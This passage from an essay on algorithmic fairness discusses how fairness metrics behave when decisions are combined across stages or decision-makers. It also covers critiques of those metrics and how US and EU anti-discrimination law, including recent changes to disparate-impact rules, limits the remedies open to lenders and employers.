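The employer now satisfies parity between men and women, but no mother sees the advertisement. Dwork and Ilvento point out that subgroup tests may not help, since employers often can't legally collect data on who is a parent. Their remedy, picking one advertiser at random before either bids, avoids the problem but shows fewer advertisements. In the earlier example, the woman would see no advertisement 25% of the time instead of 6%, and the man 50% instead of 16%.

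Several lenders making the same kind of decision can also turn a small difference into a large one. If the metric puts Ana and Ben 0.1 apart, each lender may give Ana a 20% chance of a loan and Ben a 10% chance. If both apply to five lenders that decide independently, Ana has a 67% chance of at least one loan and Ben has a 41% chance. That 26-point gap violates the Lipschitz condition, even though each lender satisfies it. However, Dwork and Ilvento prove that if everyone already has at least a 50% chance of at least one acceptance, adding another fair lender that gives everyone at least a 50% chance can't cause a violation.

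Combining decisions can also make a group test fail for no good reason. Suppose half of S have a 100% chance of approval and the other half 50%, while everyone in T has a 75% chance, so the lender satisfies parity. After two applications, 87.5% of S and about 94% of T have at least one approval, so parity fails. But no two people's chances have moved further apart, and Dwork and Ilvento regard the failure as a technicality.

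An auditor could test the whole process instead of each stage, but would still have to decide what to compare. In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork and colleagues imagine a company that is equally likely to hire Danielle and Charlie, who are equally qualified. If hired, Danielle would always get a job with a 70% chance of promotion. Charlie would have a 70% chance of getting a job with certain promotion and a 30% chance of getting one with no prospect of it. An auditor who compared their average chances would find no difference, though only Charlie would know at the start whether to expect a promotion.

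### Causes, responsibility and remedies

Fazelpour and Lipton think better tests of this kind would still leave out most of what justice requires. They draw on a distinction in political philosophy between ideal and non-ideal theory. Ideal theorists describe a perfectly just world and judge the actual one by how far it falls short. Non-ideal theorists start from an actual complaint, look for its cause and then ask who should put it right. Fazelpour and Lipton argue that fairness metrics apply ideal theory on a small scale, because each one measures the distance from some kind of equality.

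The distance doesn't show who is responsible for it. If bad schools have left people in S with lower incomes, the schools are partly responsible for the gap in the lender's approvals, and no calculation from the lender's files can show how much of that gap the lender ought to repair. Fazelpour and Lipton read the impossibility results as showing that one decision-maker, who controls only its own decisions, can't end every inequality at once, rather than that fairness is impossible.

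Comparing groups also misses wrongs that everyone suffers equally, as when a judge refuses parole to every defendant, whatever the facts.

A company that improves its score on a fairness metric may make matters worse. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives an example from college admissions in which several popular definitions of fairness would produce a less diverse and less well prepared class than the college could otherwise have admitted. One prominent definition would require the college to admit every applicant with the same probability, regardless of qualifications.

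A fairness intervention may succeed only on the data used to measure it. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study by Sariola and co-authors, who resampled hiring data to equalise the groups' base rates. Traditional measures then suggested parity between the groups, but data from audit studies still showed a disparity of about 10%. In audit studies, researchers typically send employers matched applications that differ only in signs of group membership.

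Companies nevertheless have an incentive to treat one good result as proof of fairness. Fazelpour and Lipton cite the hiring platform Pymetrics, which relied only on demographic parity to claim that its system was "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias", which parity can't establish by itself.

Fazelpour and Lipton's criticism is convincing against using metrics to define fairness, but much less so against using them to look for particular harms, and they themselves call many metrics useful diagnostics. An auditor can begin with one harm and work out what evidence it would leave. To check whether the lender refuses reliable people in S because of their postcodes, the auditor can send it matched applications that differ only in postcode. To check whether loans are ruining borrowers, the auditor can follow their credit scores after the loan. Passing either test would be good evidence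 about that harm, but not about any other.

The comparison of risk scores with actual illness, which exposed the bias in the health-risk algorithm, was a test of this kind.

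## What the law allows

Suppose an auditor finds that the lender's postcode rule approves 9% of S and 81% of T. The rule does not use group membership, but a gap that large could support a claim of disparate impact under American laws that recognise such claims. The lender could equalise the rates by using accurate scores with a threshold of 0.32 for S and 0.62 for T. An applicant in T who scored 0.5 could then claim disparate treatment, because the lender would have approved an applicant in S with the same score.

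A lender can sometimes avoid this conflict. It can defend a gap in selection rates by showing that its rule meets a real business need and that no less harmful rule would meet that need equally well. It could also replace postcode with income or payment history, without treating anyone according to their group. The conflict is hardest to avoid when every accurate rule leaves a large gap, or when a court objects that the lender chose a rule because of its effect on a group.

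### An aptitude test scored by race

American employment offices once did something very close to setting group-specific thresholds. Many used the General Aptitude Test Battery, a federal test from the 1940s, to decide which job seekers to refer to employers. Black and Hispanic candidates scored lower on average than white candidates, so referring people strictly by score would have sent employers few Black or Hispanic candidates.

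In the early 1980s the US Employment Service began promoting within-group scoring, which critics called race norming. Employment offices compared each candidate only with others in the same category (Black, Hispanic or everyone else) and gave employers the candidate's percentile within that category.

For example, the lender's scores are spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.5 in S and from 0.4 to 0.8 in T, so an applicant who scores 0.45 outranks 87.5% of S but only 12.5% of T. If the lender approved everyone above the 55th percentile of their own group, it would select 45% of each group. It would select the same people by setting score thresholds of 0.32 for S and 0.62 for T.

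After the Justice Department challenged the practice, a National Research Council committee studied it. The committee's 1989 report, *Fairness in Employment Testing*, defended score adjustments on scientific grounds. The test predicted job performance only modestly, and the groups differed much less in job performance than in test scores. Ranking by raw score therefore turned away a larger share of capable minority workers than of capable white workers.

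Opponents objected that two people who gave identical answers got different results because of their race. Congress agreed, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 made it unlawful to adjust scores on employment tests, or to "use different cutoff scores", on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Act made no exception for adjustments that correct an error in the test.

The same Act also wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination. Until then, the doctrine had rested on the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Congress required employers to justify tests that exclude one group disproportionately, but forbade them to adjust the results by group. Employers can still look for a better test. The ban on adjusting results probably covers many algorithms that score job applicants, though courts haven't settled which of them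 count as employment tests. It doesn't cover lending, which has its own rules.

### Acting on race to change an outcome

The Supreme Court addressed this dilemma in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, had held written and oral exams to choose new fire lieutenants and captains.

| Candidates who passed | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant exam | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
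| Captain exam | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

These gaps were much larger than the four-fifths rule allows, and no Black candidate ranked high enough for immediate promotion. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and won by five votes to four.

Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion held that the city engaged in disparate treatment when it discarded the exam results because of their racial pattern. The city could have justified this only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Besides the unequal pass rates, it needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job, or that it had refused an equally good alternative with less disparate impact. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, thought that the city had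 good reason to doubt the exams and that other cities had found better ways to choose officers.

Kennedy added that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. By analogy, a company takes less legal risk if it compares possible models during development than if it scraps one after seeing how it ranked real applicants. The analogy is imperfect because companies often retrain models already in use, so there may be no clear moment when design ends.

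In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the US Supreme Court ruled that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had unlawfully considered race in admissions. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the universities' aims were too vague for a court to measure, and that their programmes relied on stereotypes and had no clear end point. He also wrote that, because places were limited, favouring some applicants disadvantaged others. A university may still consider an applicant's account of how race affected their life, if it bears on that person's character or abilities.

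The ruling would make some similarity metrics very hard to defend. One is the metric in Fleisher's example of a university that adjusts SAT scores by race, even if the university had good evidence that the test was biased. But the Court did not decide whether an institution may adopt a race-neutral rule partly to broaden access. A month earlier, a federal appeals court had allowed this in a case about a selective Virginia high school that had dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for the best pupils at each middle school. The Supreme Court declined to hear that case in 2024, with two justices dissenting.

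### The federal government turns against disparate impact

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), on 23 April 2025. The order (Federal Register, 2025) commits the government to eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), agencies must give disparate-impact cases low priority and review the pending ones. The administration's main reason is that liability for unequal results pushes institutions to balance those results by race, when they should judge people as individuals.

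The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, objects in *Trump's Executive Order* that the order also pushes agencies to ask courts to lift settlements and injunctions those agencies have already won. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, so Title VII still contains the disparate impact provision added in 1991, and private citizens can still sue under it.

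The Justice Department has also warned about neutral criteria that favour minorities. In July 2025 it issued a memorandum for organisations that receive federal money. The memorandum is non-binding, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Department of Justice's "Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination"* (2025). It treats a neutral criterion as an unlawful proxy if an organisation chooses it as a substitute for a protected attribute or to benefit a protected group. Its examples include requiring "cultural competence" and recruiting in particular places because of their racial make-up. A university that followed Fazelpour and Lipton's advice to look beyond the algorithm, and recruited more widely, would therefore have to be careful about how it chose where to recruit.

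The administration's two positions are consistent, since both make lawfulness depend on intention. A postcode rule that excludes most of S by accident is lawful on this view, but one chosen to include more of S may not be.

### The new rule for lenders

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied this view to credit on 22 April 2026, when it published its revision of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The law firm Venable calls the revision the most significant change in the regulation's history (*CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The revision took effect on 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

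Since 1977 the regulation had recognised an "effects test", its name for disparate impact. The final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removes that test and adds a sentence saying that the Act does not provide for one. The CFPB relies mainly on the statute's wording. Federal housing law, for example, forbids a seller to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and in 2015 the Supreme Court read that phrase as covering consequences as well as motives. The credit statute has no such phrase, so the CFPB concludes that it covers only disparate treatment.

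Opponents replied that the housing law's section on loans has no such phrase either, yet the Supreme Court held that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB answers that this section is next to an exemption for property appraisers, which would be pointless unless the law covered disparate impact. Opponents also cited a 1976 Senate report, which said courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. Both sides have a respectable textual argument, and a court will have to settle the dispute.

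The CFPB fears that lenders will balance results by race to avoid being sued, and will give up useful innovations whose effects they can't predict. It quotes *Ricci* on the "racial thumb on the scales", though those words come from Justice Antonin Scalia's separate opinion, not the Court's holding. Critics answered that the CFPB had given no example of a lender balancing results in this way, and that intent is very hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the CFPB's proposal opposed it.

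The CFPB's worry has some basis, since vendors of hiring software treat the four-fifths rule as a hard constraint. Some critics argued that lending differs from hiring because borrowers don't compete for a fixed number of loans. That is often true, but borrowers do compete when a lender has money for only 450 loans.

Under the new commentary, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it is a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected attribute. A manager who picks a postcode rule to keep out S still breaks the law, but a lender whose algorithm produces the same rule without anyone intending it probably doesn't, at least under this Act. The intention test therefore gives little protection against the kind of redundant encoding that worried Dwork and colleagues most.

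A disparate learning process may give weight to a feature because it marks out members of S, as hair length did for women in the simulation by Lipton and colleagues. A lender that did this on purpose could also fall within the new wording, because of the word "advantaging". If a lender dropped postcode because postcode doesn't predict repayment within either group, it would have a neutral reason and a much better defence.

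The regulation also affects parity because its commentary still bars credit scoring systems from using any protected attribute except age as a variable, and from counting age against an older applicant. This leaves few ways to score S and T differently.

The CFPB also restricted special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders reserve credit for disadvantaged people. A profit-making lender could previously limit such a programme to one racial group if its members probably would not otherwise get credit, or would get it on worse terms. It may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. If it uses another protected attribute, such as religion, it must have evidence that each borrower would otherwise have been denied the loan because of that attribute. *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the CFPB withdrew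 its six-year-old guidance on these programmes in June. The programmes came closest in American credit law to the fair affirmative action that Dwork and colleagues proposed.

Lenders also asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own decisions. The CFPB declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. Its commentary still mentions self-tests, in which a lender may use information it can't consider when judging an application. Measuring a gap between groups therefore seems fairly safe, but it is less clear what a lender may do after finding one.

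Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Fair housing organisations filed one in Washington on 27 May 2026 (Casey, 2026, *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing a federal rule change removes protections*). Their co-plaintiffs include BLDS, which sells statistical analysis to banks and others, and the software company SolasAI (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026, *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule*). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other on 29 October. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports their side's view that credit discrimination persists, sometimes in disguised forms in products that use AI. Neither suit has produced a reported ruling.

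### The states and the Workday case

The CFPB's rule doesn't change the Fair Housing Act, so mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under federal law. Many states recognise such claims too. In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states, including California and New York, issued joint guidance, the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They say that disparate impact law remains constitutional and enforceable, and that it can expose unconscious prejudice and well-disguised deliberate discrimination. A national lender may therefore have to meet an effects test in one state but not in another.

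New Jersey has gone further than most. In December 2025 its civil rights division adopted a detailed rule on disparate impact that covers jobs, housing and home loans. The Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, sued to block it on 3 September 2026. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, sets out the association's complaint:

- A challenger can cite national or census figures instead of the lender's own applicants, and need not show that the gap is large.
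- The lender, not the challenger, must prove that no less discriminatory method would have achieved its aim.
- An interest in increasing access for an underserved group can justify a practice that someone has challenged.

The association argues that the surest way to comply would be to consider race, which federal law forbids. But it is describing the rule in the terms that suit it best. A lender could also comply by using a less harmful lending rule that ignores race, if one exists. No judge had ruled on the case when Romero wrote.

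Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which it defined to include unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment. It exempted a company's use of AI to test its own systems for bias or to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity. The legislature postponed the Act and then replaced it in May 2026, before its main duties had taken effect. Colorado's legislation has also faced a lawsuit.

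The best-known American case about hiring software is a private suit, so the executive order doesn't stop it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through systems run by the software company Workday and got none. He sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate impact claims to continue. The judge accepted that a software company could be liable as an agent of the employers who use its tools. In May 2025 the judge also let the age claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday denies discriminating, and Mobley has not yet proved that its software did. Disparate impact matters to people in Mobley's position because an applicant who sees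 only rejections has almost no way to prove what a software company intended.

### The European Union

European law also distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. No European government has tried to abolish the ban on indirect discrimination. EU rules on race and sex cover services such as lending, but those on age and religion mainly cover employment, so borrowers' protection on those grounds depends more on national law.

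A case from Bulgaria resembles redlining. In a mainly Roma district, the electricity company CHEZ placed meters six or seven metres above the ground, where customers could hardly read them. Elsewhere it placed them below two metres. The company said it did this to prevent tampering. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had acted because of the residents' ethnic origin, and otherwise indirect discrimination unless the company could justify it. The Court also held that the law protected the complainant, a shopkeeper who was not Roma. Similar reasoning could help the 30 reliable people in T whom the redlining lender refused because most of their neighbours belonged to S.

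European courts are wary of automatic preferences, however. In 1995 the Court of Justice rejected a rule in the German city of Bremen that automatically promoted women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. Two years later it accepted a similar preference that allowed for exceptions based on each candidate's circumstances. A fixed lower threshold for women would look more like the rule the Court rejected. These cases concerned public jobs, and it is unclear how far a lender could go to compensate for past disadvantage.

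European data protection law limits the use of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin and health, which makes discrimination hard to measure. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring and hiring systems. They may process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but they must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also limit access to the sensitive data, not share it with other companies, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the companies that use them.

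This permission covers finding and correcting bias, not deciding who gets a loan. The law's list of sensitive data does not include sex or age, so companies can use them for testing under the ordinary data protection rules.

### Which remedies are lawful

The table gives the position in broad terms. Particular state and national laws may be stricter.

| Remedy | US hiring | US lending | European Union |
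|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the protected attribute | Permitted, but disparate impact claims remain | Generally required; impact claims remain for mortgages and in some states | Permitted, but indirect discrimination claims remain |
| Use group-specific thresholds | Banned for employment tests | Very likely disparate treatment | Automatic preferences discouraged; scope for exceptions uncertain |
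| Use the attribute in training but hide it from the rule | Uncertain | Uncertain, and riskier if the aim is to advantage a group | Uncertain; sensitive data may be used only under strict conditions |
| Choose a less harmful model | Safer during design than after results | Permitted for neutral reasons; uncertain if the reason is its effect on a group | Encouraged, since a rule must be necessary |
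| Measure gaps between groups | Permitted | Permitted in self-tests; no clear answer on estimated race | Permitted, with safeguards for sensitive data |

Collecting better information about everyone carries the least legal risk in all three columns. A lender that asked every applicant for evidence of informal loans would apply one standard to everybody, and could defend the change as a way to predict repayment even if reliable people in S gained most from it.
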